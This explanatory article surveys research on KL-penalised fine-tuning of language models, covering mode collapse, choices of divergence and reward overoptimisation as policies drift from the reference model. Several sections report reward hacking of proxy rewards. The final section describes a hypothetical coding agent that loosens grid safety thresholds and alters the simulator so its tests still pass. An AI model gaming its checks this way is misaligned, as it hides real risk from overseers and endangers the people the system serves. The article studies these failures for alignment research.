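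This tendency favours the nearest solution but doesn't limit how far away that solution can be. In Gao and colleagues' experiments without a KL penalty, the divergence kept growing. If only one answer earns a reward and the original model gives it once in a billion attempts, even the closest policy that always gives that answer is 20.7 nats away.

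## Why do tuned models give less varied answers?

Tuned models give less varied answers partly because the exact optimum of the penalised objective can itself be narrow, and partly because training often ends up narrower than that optimum. This happens even though the penalty discourages the policy from moving away from a reference model that is usually varied. The optimum gives a positive probability to every response the reference model could produce, but that probability can be so small, say $10^{-40}$, that the response will never appear in practice. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that the penalty prevents mode collapse, the usual name for concentration on a few outputs, but the proof doesn't rule out such concentration in practice because it relies on these probabilities merely being positive.

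### When the optimum is narrow

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the policy that perfect training would produce. This policy would match the tilted distribution, which multiplies the ratio of any two responses' probabilities under the reference model by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in their rewards.

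Suppose B and D in the four-response example are both correct. The reference model gives B 30 percent of the time and D 5 percent. If their rewards are equal, B stays six times as common as D at every $\beta$. If D scores 0.1 higher and $\beta = 0.01$, tilting multiplies the odds in D's favour by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. D then becomes roughly 3,700 times as common as B. With $\beta = 0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the factor is $e^{100}$, or about $2.7\times10^{43}$. A learned reward model rarely gives two answers the same score, so with a small $\beta$ the ideal policy nearly always gives the top-scoring answer, even if people would hardly notice the difference in quality.

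The formula also predicts when a rarer but better answer overtakes a common one. In the example, this happens when $\beta$ falls below $0.1/\ln 6$, or 0.056. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this kind of prediction on a small problem with 100 possible outputs and two peaks, which scored 0.75 and 1. The formula predicted a switch at a $\beta$ of about 0.13, and the trained policy's more likely peak changed between 0.15 and 0.10.

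Their case is weaker when rewards are equal, as is usual for correct answers to a mathematics problem. They count a distribution as varied only if every high-reward response has a high probability. A six-to-one split fails that test, but the reference model already had the same split, so the ideal policy has neither reduced nor increased the variety among the correct answers here.

### Raising the reward for rare answers

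GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), adjusts the reward so that all good responses become equally likely at the optimum. The trainer sets a threshold for a good response and picks as an anchor, $z$, the good response in the batch that the reference model finds most probable. Responses below the threshold keep their rewards. Each good response $y$ gets

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

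The bonus exactly cancels the reference model's preference for the anchor. With $\beta = 0.01$, D needs a bonus of only $0.01 \times \ln 6$, or 0.018, to become as common as B. The extra variety increases the divergence from the reference model, from 1.05 nats for the filtered model's six-to-one split to 1.41 nats for an even split. MARA also gives up some of the fluency that the penalty was meant to protect. Above the threshold, a clumsy response is as likely as a fluent one, so clumsy responses can be screened out only through the reward.

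In the simplest test, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model received a reward of 1 for answering either "1" or "2". All but one of the runs with the ordinary KL penalty ended up giving only one of the two answers, usually "1", which the original model was more likely to give. With MARA, many runs gave both answers about equally often and still received nearly the full reward.

This result shows more collapse than the theory predicts. The two answers had equal rewards, so an optimal policy would have kept the original ratio between them. Runs that ended with only 2s, the less likely answer, had clearly moved away from that optimum, so something in the training itself must have reduced the variety of their answers.

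The gains on realistic tasks were smaller. On open-ended chat prompts, GX-Chen and colleagues scored a 1.7-billion-parameter model using a reward model not used in training. The score was 1.28 after ordinary training and 1.45 with MARA. The average number of distinct kinds of answer rose from 3.88 to 4.14, a difference within the margin of error. A version of MARA with the reversed penalty scored 1.60 and averaged 4.62 kinds of answer. However, every trained model was less varied than the original on a measure of how much answers differed in meaning.

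They also tested MARA on models that generate candidate drug molecules, where a chemist wants many different good candidates from a limited number of evaluations. MARA found 4 to 12 percent more unique high-scoring molecules than REINVENT, a standard method, with about the same variety in structure.

### When the network cannot represent the target

A second explanation is that the ideal policy is varied but the network cannot represent it. Dymetman illustrates this with a three-token example that has 27 possible sequences. The 9 valid sequences are those whose first and last tokens match, but the policy selects the last token based only on the middle one.

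The reference model's entropy is about 3.1 nats, and the filtered model's is about 2.0. That drop is harmless because it comes from removing wrong answers. The trained policy's entropy fell much further as $\beta$ decreased.

| β | Entropy of the policy | Most common outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 nats | 000 (37%), the rest widely spread |
| 0.2 | 1.10 nats | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
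| 0.1 | 0.22 nats | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 nats | 000 (99.6%) |

This policy can easily produce sequences such as 000 and 111 by repeating the previous token. The other six valid sequences, such as 010, hold about 49 percent of the filtered model's probability, but a policy that covers them all often produces the wrong last token because it can't determine the right one. Dymetman calculated which policy of this kind best covers the filtered model, meaning the one with the smallest KL divergence averaged over the filtered model's outputs. Only 39 percent of that policy's outputs are valid, compared with 35 percent for the reference model.

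With a small $\beta$, the objective strongly favours the repetitive policy. At $\beta = 0.01$, raising the share of valid outputs from 39 to 100 percent offsets the penalty on 61 nats of divergence.

This explains why the policy narrows to three outputs, but not why it then narrows to one. A policy that repeats its first token can produce 000, 111 and 222 in the reference model's proportions, and all its outputs are valid. It is closer to the reference model than a policy that produces only 000, so it scores higher under the penalised objective at every $\beta$. Gradient ascent did not find this policy, just as it failed when the policy could represent the filtered model exactly.

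A real language model can attend to the first token, so it does not have this particular limitation. Dymetman presents the mechanism as a qualitative prediction for larger models, reasoning that memorising one valid answer is much easier than reproducing the right proportions among all of them.

### Does reverse KL seek a single mode?

Many researchers blame the direction of the KL divergence. The usual penalty is reverse KL, which averages over the policy's own outputs, whereas forward KL averages over the outputs of the other distribution. Under a common rule of thumb, reverse KL seeks one mode and forward KL covers them all. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) accordingly traces the loss of variety to reverse KL.

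The rule applies when a simple distribution has to approximate a complicated one. GX-Chen and colleagues illustrate it by fitting a single bell curve to a target with two peaks. Minimising reverse KL places the curve on one peak, while minimising forward KL stretches it across both and puts probability in the gap between them. But if the fitted distribution can set the probability of each outcome separately, both directions recover both peaks. The rule therefore depends on how limited the policy is, as in the three-token example, where the policy with the best coverage was mostly wrong.

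The rule also concerns the distance between a policy and a training target, whereas the KL penalty measures the distance between a policy and the reference model. These two distances are easy to confuse with reverse KL, because training with a reverse-KL penalty also minimises the reverse KL divergence from the tilted distribution. But GX-Chen and colleagues proved that training with a forward-KL penalty does not minimise the forward KL divergence from any fixed target, except in trivial cases such as a constant reward. The rule therefore does not imply that a forward-KL penalty will give broad coverage.

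A forward KL penalty changes the optimum to the one Tang and Munos gave for the reversed divergence. Answers with equal rewards still keep the same probability ratio as in the reference model, so on tasks with yes-or-no rewards the ideal policy has no more variety among its correct answers than under the original penalty.

When rewards differ, the direction of the penalty has a large effect. Suppose the reference model gives only two answers, each half the time, and one scores 0.1 higher than the other. The table shows how much more common the better answer becomes at each optimum.

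| β | Reverse-KL penalty | Forward-KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 0.001 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ to 1 | 200 to 1 |

The ratio grows exponentially with $1/\beta$ under the reverse penalty and only about linearly under the forward one. A forward penalty can still produce a lopsided policy, but at $\beta = 0.01$ the second answer would appear about once in 21 responses instead of almost never.

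Using forward KL instead to measure the distance from a target amounts to imitating samples from that target. When the target is the filtered model, a trainer can draw responses from the reference model, keep the correct ones and fine-tune on them. If a correct answer makes up 5 percent of this training data, the policy incurs a large loss if it stops producing that answer. Getting the samples is difficult, especially for problems that the reference model rarely solves.

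Li, Li and colleagues wanted this kind of coverage without sampling from the target. Their method takes a group of the policy's responses, assigns each a target share that increases with its reward, and penalises the squared difference between those shares and the policy's relative preferences. A squared difference is the same whichever distribution comes first, so the method does not really test forward against reverse KL. The method cannot restore a solution that the policy has stopped sampling, but it raised a solution-quality score on difficult optimisation puzzles, such as route planning, from 40.1 to 43.9 percent.

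### Training with other divergences

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, made the filtered model the explicit target and varied the divergence. They used α-divergences, a family that runs from forward KL at $\alpha = 0$ to reverse KL at $\alpha = 1$. If $\pi_*$ is the filtered model, each sampled response receives a training signal of

$$\left(\frac{\pi_*(y)}{\pi(y)}\right)^{1-\alpha} - 1,$$

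which they capped at 10 to keep training stable. An incorrect response gets −1, because the filtered model never produces it. A correct response gets 0 if the policy already produces it as often as the filtered model does. If the policy produces it 100 times less often, it gets 9 at $\alpha = 0.5$ but only 0.005 at $\alpha = 0.999$. A low $\alpha$ thus rewards the policy for recovering neglected answers. Near $\alpha = 1$ all correct answers get almost the same signal, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

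They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step, and tested it on 200 unseen problems. Ordinary GRPO, without a KL penalty, did much better than the original model with one attempt, but the original had overtaken it once both were allowed 16 attempts. On one problem they examined, GRPO produced 16 identical proofs. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the model solved more problems within 256 attempts than with any other method, and still did considerably better than the original with one attempt. With $\alpha$ at 0.995 or higher, it matched ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts and usually solved more problems when given many attempts.

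Kruszewski and colleagues conclude from this that the target is sound and that the choice of divergence reduces variety. GX-Chen and colleagues blame the target instead. Much of the disagreement comes from different standards. Kruszewski and colleagues want to preserve the reference model's proportions among correct answers, which the filtered model does by definition. GX-Chen and colleagues want all good answers to be about equally likely.

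The proof experiment also partly supports the ordinary penalty. Adding a strong reverse-KL penalty to GRPO, with $\beta = 0.1$, improved single-attempt accuracy and barely changed the number of problems solved in 256 attempts. The tuned model failed on only three problems that the original model could solve, the same number as with $\alpha = 0.25$. The penalty protected variety here, though $\alpha = 0.25$ gave better results overall. Kruszewski and colleagues could not tell whether low values of $\alpha$ help because they have a better optimum or because they guide training along a better path, and suggest raising $\alpha$ gradually during training to find out.

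Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, tested other divergences on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that translated questions into database queries. They trained it on the BIRD benchmark and also tested it on another, Spider. They tried forward KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which treats the two distributions symmetrically by comparing each with their average. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly in a single attempt, always picking the most probable token, and at least once in 16 sampled attempts.

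| Method | BIRD, 1 attempt | BIRD, 16 attempts | Spider, 1 attempt | Spider, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 |

On BIRD, reverse and forward KL did equally well, and both preserved more variety than training with no penalty. Among the database benchmarks, forward KL had a clear advantage only on Spider. The gap between forward and reverse KL was larger when the same models attempted mathematics problems, with 8 to 64 attempts each. The original model averaged 60.4 percent, forward KL 61.0, GRPO without a penalty 52.4 and reverse KL 48.5. Using a reverse-KL penalty while training on database questions evidently did nothing to protect mathematical ability.

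The forward-KL and Jensen–Shannon versions also changed which questions carried a penalty. Li, Zhou and colleagues first sampled eight answers to each training question from the original model. If at least six were correct, they used the question to rehearse a stored correct answer. On all other questions, they trained for reward with no penalty. The forward-KL version therefore in effect imitates the original model's correct answers on questions it had already mastered. Some of this version's advantage may come from rehearsal and from the freedom to change on hard questions, rather than from the direction of the divergence.

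The amount of rehearsal also matters. When the team used the whole training set for both rehearsal and reward, the Jensen–Shannon version answered 76.6 percent of BIRD questions within 16 attempts, more than the original model. But its accuracy with one attempt fell to 57.4 percent, below GRPO's.

Stronger starting models may lose less during tuning. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained and tested on mathematics, its average many-attempt score rose under every method. The score was 65.4 percent before training, 67.7 with GRPO, 68.0 with reverse KL, 70.4 with forward KL and 70.7 with Jensen–Shannon.

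### Does the pursuit of reward itself cause collapse?

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the main cause is neither the penalty nor the network but the goal of maximising average reward. They study the simplest possible policy, which has one adjustable score for each outcome and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. If training follows the exact gradient of average reward, the probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$ of two outcomes change according to

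$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j,$$

where $a_i$ is the reward of outcome $i$ minus the policy's current average reward. If two outcomes are equally good and better than average, the more common one gains faster simply because it is more common. That makes it more common still.

The effect is real but slower than the exponential takeover that Sinha and colleagues describe. In the earlier example, the two correct answers have probabilities of 30 and 5 percent. If we treat the wrong answers as a single outcome with the remaining 65 percent, solving the equations gives these ratios between the correct answers.

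| Correct responses overall | Common correct answer to rare one |
|---|---|
| 35% (start) | 6 to 1 |
| 90% | 21 to 1 |
| 99% | 68 to 1 |
| 99.9% | 213 to 1 |

The ratio grows only while the policy still makes mistakes. Once nearly every response is correct, no answer is much better than average, so the ratio almost stops growing.

Sinha and colleagues say that the KL penalty merely opposes this drift. That is a fair description of training with a weak penalty, but the equation no longer holds once the objective includes a penalty. With any positive $\beta$, the exact optimum restores the six-to-one ratio, but the pull towards it can be very weak. When the ratio has reached 68 to 1, a penalty with $\beta = 0.001$ favours the rare answer by only 0.0024 units of reward. Noise in training can easily outweigh a difference that small, which may be why the model that had to answer "1" or "2" lost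 one of its answers despite the penalty.

In another of their experiments, two goals on a grid had equal rewards, but 35 paths led to one and only 7 to the other. The policy also received a bonus for entropy. A policy that used all 42 paths equally would reach the second goal one time in six. With ordinary GRPO, the policy reached both goals early in training but eventually went to the first almost every time.

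One remedy divides each outcome's reward by the fraction of the current group of samples in which it appears. If two correct answers each earn a reward of 1, and one appears 12 times in a group of 16 while the other appears 4 times, their rewards become 1.33 and 4. In the ideal case, the policy converges to giving each outcome a probability proportional to its original reward.

They tested this on puzzles with several valid solutions and measured the share of those solutions that the model found. The share rose from 16.0 to 43.9 percent for inferring causal graphs, from 31.6 to 90.0 percent for reconstructing three-dimensional shapes, and from 9.5 to 60.7 percent for finding logical rules. The result for causal graphs came from the best of 15 combinations of group size and a cap on the correction. The worst gave 17.6 percent, barely better than ordinary GRPO.

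Their results on drug molecules are harder to interpret. On one task, REINVENT found about one molecule above the lower score threshold within 5,000 evaluations, while the new method found 1,478. But GX-Chen and colleagues reported that REINVENT found its first 100 such molecules after about 1,400 evaluations on a task with the same name and threshold. The two set-ups must have differed in some important way, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

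Dividing by frequency works best when outcomes are easy to recognise and count. In a group of 16 long essays or proofs, every text is usually different, so each has a frequency of 1 in 16 and the correction changes nothing. To use the method there, a trainer would first have to decide which texts count as the same answer.

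## What happens to true quality as the policy moves away?

True quality usually rises at first, as the policy moves towards responses that score well, and then falls as errors in the proxy reward begin to dominate. The KL divergence limits how far the true reward can move in either direction. The turning point depends mostly on the quality of the proxy, and so on the amount of preference data used to train it.

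### The square-root bound

Let $\mu$ be the average of some reward $r$ under the reference model, and let $K$ be the policy's divergence in nats. The identity for the penalised objective holds for every positive $\beta$, and dropping its last term, which is never positive, leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mu \;\le\; \beta K + \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{(r-\mu)/\beta}\big].$$

Now suppose the reward has a Gaussian-like spread $\sigma$ under the reference model. This means that the average of $e^{t(r-\mu)}$ is at most $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$ for every number $t$, as it is for a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Setting $t = 1/\beta$ gives

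$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mu \;\le\; \beta K + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

The right side is smallest at $\beta = \sigma/\sqrt{2K}$, where the two terms are equal and add up to $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. So a policy 2 nats from the reference model can raise the average reward by at most $2\sigma$, and doubling that limit takes 8 nats.

The same proof works for $-r$, so the average reward cannot fall by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ either. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, states the bound in this two-sided form. It applies to any reward, including a true reward that played no part in training. However inaccurate the proxy is, a policy with a KL divergence of 2 nats can lower a true reward of this kind by at most two of its own standard deviations.

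That guarantee holds only if the assumption about spread does. Suppose the true reward has a standard deviation of 1 on ordinary responses, but one response in a million is a disaster with a reward of −1,000. The overall standard deviation is still only about 1.4, and plugging it into the formula would wrongly put the greatest loss at 1 nat at about 2 points. But a policy 1 nat away can produce the disaster 9.5 percent of the time, which lowers the average reward by about 95 points. Heavy-tailed rewards also break the bound on gains.

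Mroueh points out that when the assumption does hold, no training algorithm can exceed the limit, because the limit depends only on the reward's distribution under the reference model. Best-of-n sampling already comes close. With normally distributed rewards, the best of 1,000 responses scores $3.24\sigma$ above average, while the limit at the corresponding KL divergence of 5.9 nats is $3.44\sigma$.

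### From the proxy to the true reward

A policy tuned on a proxy $r$ may gain much less of the true reward $r^*$. Shift both rewards so that they average zero under the reference model, and let $\pi_\beta$ be the tilted distribution for the proxy. Its penalised proxy score is exactly $\beta\log Z$. Its penalised true score can be at most $\beta\log Z^*$, the best that any policy could achieve on the true reward. Both scores contain the same KL penalty, so subtracting one from the other removes it:

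$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[r^*] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[r] - \beta\log\frac{Z}{Z^*}.$$

The ratio $Z/Z^*$ is the average of $e^{(r-r^*)/\beta}$ over responses from the ideal policy for the true reward. If the proxy reward is too high on those responses, the true gain is smaller than the proxy gain.

Mroueh uses this inequality to explain why true reward eventually declines, but has to assume that the overrating grows in proportion to the ideal policy's divergence from the reference model. Overrating that grows this way must eventually overtake a term that grows only with the square root of the divergence. An error of this kind would produce a decline, but the argument doesn't show that real proxies have it. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a similar bound for a softened version of best-of-n, which favours high-scoring responses without always choosing the top one.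 Selecting as hard as possible is best when the proxy is accurate, but an intermediate strength is best when it is not.

Some errors in the proxy shrink the gain in true reward without ever causing a decline. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. At 8 nats, the ideal policy raises the proxy by 5.7 points and the true reward by 2.8, while a perfect proxy would raise the true reward by 4. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but the true reward keeps rising as the policy moves away. It would decline only if the proxy got worse along the way.

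### The founding experiment

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure the decline carefully. Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage of many training runs, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with this "gold" model, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They kept a tenth of these comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

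The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, two curves fitted the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \gamma d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \gamma\log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes the initial gain and $\gamma$ the damage from overoptimisation. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\gamma$ and returns to its starting level at twice that value, where the divergence in nats is four times what it was at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve declines more gently and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the divergence at its peak.

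Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 10. The slope of their reinforcement learning formula becomes infinite as $d$ approaches zero, which conflicts with the square-root bound. The gold scores had a standard deviation of 1, so with a Gaussian-like spread the gain could not exceed $1.41d$. They acknowledge that the formula probably fails near zero, but the alternatives they tried fitted worse or needed an extra constant.

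Larger proxies did better. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was almost the same for all proxies, while $\gamma$ decreased smoothly as proxy size increased. A larger policy did not cause more overoptimisation. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and gained less, but both scores peaked at nearly the same divergence.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped, but going through the same 2,000 four times did not.

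These smooth curves are averages over many questions, and single questions can look different. One was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 responses, as scored by a 12-million-parameter proxy, was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole and had the highest gold score of all, 0.55.

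Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding extra length well after the extra length stops helping. This explanation is plausible because independent normal noise could not have produced a decline, but they did not test it separately.

The gold model is also an imperfect substitute for people. It has the same architecture as the proxies, so they may share errors that two unrelated judges would not. The experiment cannot measure any gap between the gold model's scores and what people want. The policies were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, so Gao and colleagues warn against extrapolating the curves to systems that can.

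### The penalty as early stopping

In the same experiments, Gao and colleagues tested whether the KL penalty improves true quality. They trained a policy with several values of $\beta$ and plotted the gold score against the divergence reached. All the runs followed the same curve. A larger $\beta$ made the policy settle earlier on that curve, much like stopping an unpenalised run at that point. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score.

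The geometry predicts the higher proxy score, because the penalty pulls the policy towards the tilted distribution. But if the extra proxy reward comes from the proxy's errors, the more efficient policy is only better at exploiting those errors.

Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. They also could not explain why PPO's own limit on update size seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty.

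*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on scores from a 14-billion-parameter judge, using KL penalty coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. According to a stronger judge, the trained policies showed similar reward hacking at every setting.

Other evidence suggests that true quality depends on how the policy moves away from the reference, as well as how far. Ackermann and colleagues compared reference resets with a schedule that kept the original reference model but lowered $\beta$ in each round. Both have the same ideal optimum, yet resets gave better summaries. Training for longer between resets also gave a higher true reward, as measured by a larger reward model, at the same divergence.

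Their result on school mathematics, where the penalty stopped a model from exploiting errors in its judge, is also more favourable to the penalty. But that comparison was between final scores. The unpenalised model may have improved before it collapsed, so stopping it at the right moment might have recovered some of the benefit. A trainer without access to the true reward may not know when to stop, though, and a penalty at least makes the policy converge.

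### Why nats do not compare methods

The effect of a given KL divergence on true quality depends on the training method. Gao and colleagues found that quality took far more KL to peak, and to decline from that peak, under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n. Best-of-n only selects among the reference model's responses, whereas reinforcement learning changes the policy step by step, and many of those changes are unrelated to reward.

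Changes in wording can add several nats of KL without affecting either reward, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour substantially and add little KL. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare how strongly different methods have optimised, although it gives clean trends within one method. A KL budget that is safe for best-of-n is not necessarily right for PPO.

The proxy score is a better basis for comparison. The two methods looked much more alike when gold score was plotted against proxy score. Reinforcement learning initially needed a higher proxy score to reach the same gold score, but its gold score then peaked higher.

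They also used their formula to estimate the benefit of training a new proxy on fresh comparisons as the policy moves. If a run covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, each with a new proxy, the predicted gold score rises by $\gamma d\log k$. Four stages would quadruple the best achievable score. This assumes that every stage gains as much as the first, which cannot continue indefinitely. They did not test the prediction, but it shows why training a fresh proxy may help more than changing $\beta$.

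### The same decline without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, and the paper that introduced it left open whether it suffers from overoptimisation. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that it does. They tuned models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same log ratios. They ran each method with seven values of $\beta$ and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

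With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With a loose constraint, the best results came after training on only about a quarter of the data, and further training made the summaries worse. The 1-billion-parameter model began to decline almost immediately, while the largest model showed little or no decline under IPO.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in the square root of the divergence, the form of their best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a rise and fall in win rate but don't determine the curve's exact shape.

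This happens because the loss does not constrain responses that nobody has compared. For example, if two people disagree about which of two responses is better, a policy can minimise the DPO loss while almost always giving a third. Rafailov and colleagues confirmed in a small simulation that all three methods shift probability to sequences outside the data.

A trainer would have trouble detecting this decline from the usual training statistics, because for DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the accuracy in ranking pairs had much relation to the win rate. Correcting for summary length changed the relation between win rate and divergence, but the win rate still declined.

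*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) describes the same pattern, with quality peaking after 30 to 40 percent of the data. Its remedy uses importance sampling, which reweights old data to correct for its having come from a different distribution. The method reached higher win rates with a much smaller divergence, and its performance stayed level or kept improving late in training. As in the other studies, a model, not a person, judged the quality.

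### How the budget should grow with the data

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean rule for its effect. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one, in which the achievable gain in true reward depends on the smaller of the KL budget and the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

Their model is deliberately simple. There is a large pool of possible responses with independent, normally distributed true rewards of standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability $p$. The policy learns about the rewards only from $M$ comparisons between pairs of responses, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or the prompt. Its gain $\Delta$ over the reference model then satisfies

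$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The part with $K$ is the square-root bound. The other part comes from the number of comparisons. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gives an average reward. At best, the policy finds the best of roughly $2pM$ responses, and the best of $N$ normally distributed rewards is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above average. This limit applies however the trainer uses the data, and noise in the comparisons cannot raise it.

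Suppose that $p$ is 1 percent. The table shows the divergence beyond which the data, and not the budget, set the limit.

| Comparisons | Useful KL budget | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 4.1 nats | 2.9σ |
| 30,000 | 6.4 nats | 3.6σ |
| 300,000 | 8.7 nats | 4.2σ |
| 3,000,000 | 11.0 nats | 4.7σ |

Aouad and colleagues recommend that the budget grow like $\log(pM)$, so ten times as much data justifies about 2.3 more nats, whatever the value of $p$. A smaller budget wastes information in the data, and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

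They also prove that a policy can achieve a gain of this form. Their construction completely ranks about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses by comparing every pair. For very large $M$, the resulting gain is within a factor of $\sqrt2$ of the upper limit, but at realistic sizes the gap can be wider. With 300,000 comparisons, the construction ranks 774 responses, of which only about eight suit a given prompt. The best of eight is about $1.4\sigma$ above average, a third of the limit in the table. The useful budget in the construction also grows by only 1.15 nats for each tenfold increase in data. The theory is therefore more useful for predicting this slow growth than for setting a particular budget.

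The proof also does not explain why true reward declines. Its proxy is the best possible estimate of each response's true reward given the data. With such a proxy, the expected true gain equals the expected proxy gain, so a larger KL budget can never reduce expected true reward, and any excess has no effect. The decline in real experiments must come from proxies that use their data less well.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, sampled 600 responses to each from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and paired them up. This gave up to 300,000 comparisons, on which they trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each of 128 new prompts, they drew 8,192 responses and applied best-of-$n$ at many values of $n$, reaching a KL divergence of about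 8 nats. They recorded the highest average true reward each proxy achieved.

That peak grew with the square root of $\log M$, as predicted. For the smallest proxy the fit had an $R^2$ of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for growth with $\sqrt M$ and 0.571 for growth in proportion to $M$. The fits for the larger proxies were almost as good, at 0.989 and 0.972. Replacing best-of-n with a tilted distribution over the same samples made little difference.

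Growth with $\log M$ itself ($R^2 = 0.990$) fitted the smallest proxy almost as well as the predicted growth with $\sqrt{\log M}$. It fitted that proxy slightly better when the team added realistic noise, which reversed about a third of the labels. The two forms are hard to distinguish because $\log M$ only doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and over that range its square root is nearly linear in $\log M$. With noiseless labels, the square root fitted the larger proxies better. The experiment strongly supports very slow growth, but gives weaker support to the square-root form.

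The recommended budget has less direct support, because the team fitted the height of the peak, not the divergence at which it occurs. The team also trained no policies and only selected or reweighted responses from the reference model. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that reinforcement learning would need more nats to reach the same point. The growth rule may also hold for PPO, but the numbers in the table probably do not.

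### When strong optimisation ends in catastrophe

In these experiments, overoptimisation produced poor summaries and odd answers. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines when overoptimisation would be catastrophic. Its example is a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent relaxes the safety thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so the tests still pass. Both scores improve while the risk of a major blackout grows.

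They define catastrophe using two baselines. The first is the value of an uninformed policy, such as an untrained network, which achieves nothing but does little harm. The second is the value when a highly capable agent maximises an objective unrelated to what people want. They argue that the second is usually far lower, because a capable agent can rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen safety threshold between the two.

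Their main theorem gives the least information about the true reward that the proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe. Let $V^\dagger$ be the safety threshold and $\varepsilon$ a number slightly above the value of pursuing an unrelated goal. Let $q$ be the greatest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. The proxy must then contain at least

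$$\frac{1}{q}\left(V^\dagger\log_2\frac{V^\dagger}{\varepsilon} + (1-V^\dagger)\log_2\frac{1-V^\dagger}{1-\varepsilon}\right)$$

bits of information. The expression in brackets measures how hard it is to identify a safe outcome. The factor $1/q$ arises because any particular safe outcome will probably turn out to be unattainable, so the designer must in effect supply a long list of alternatives.

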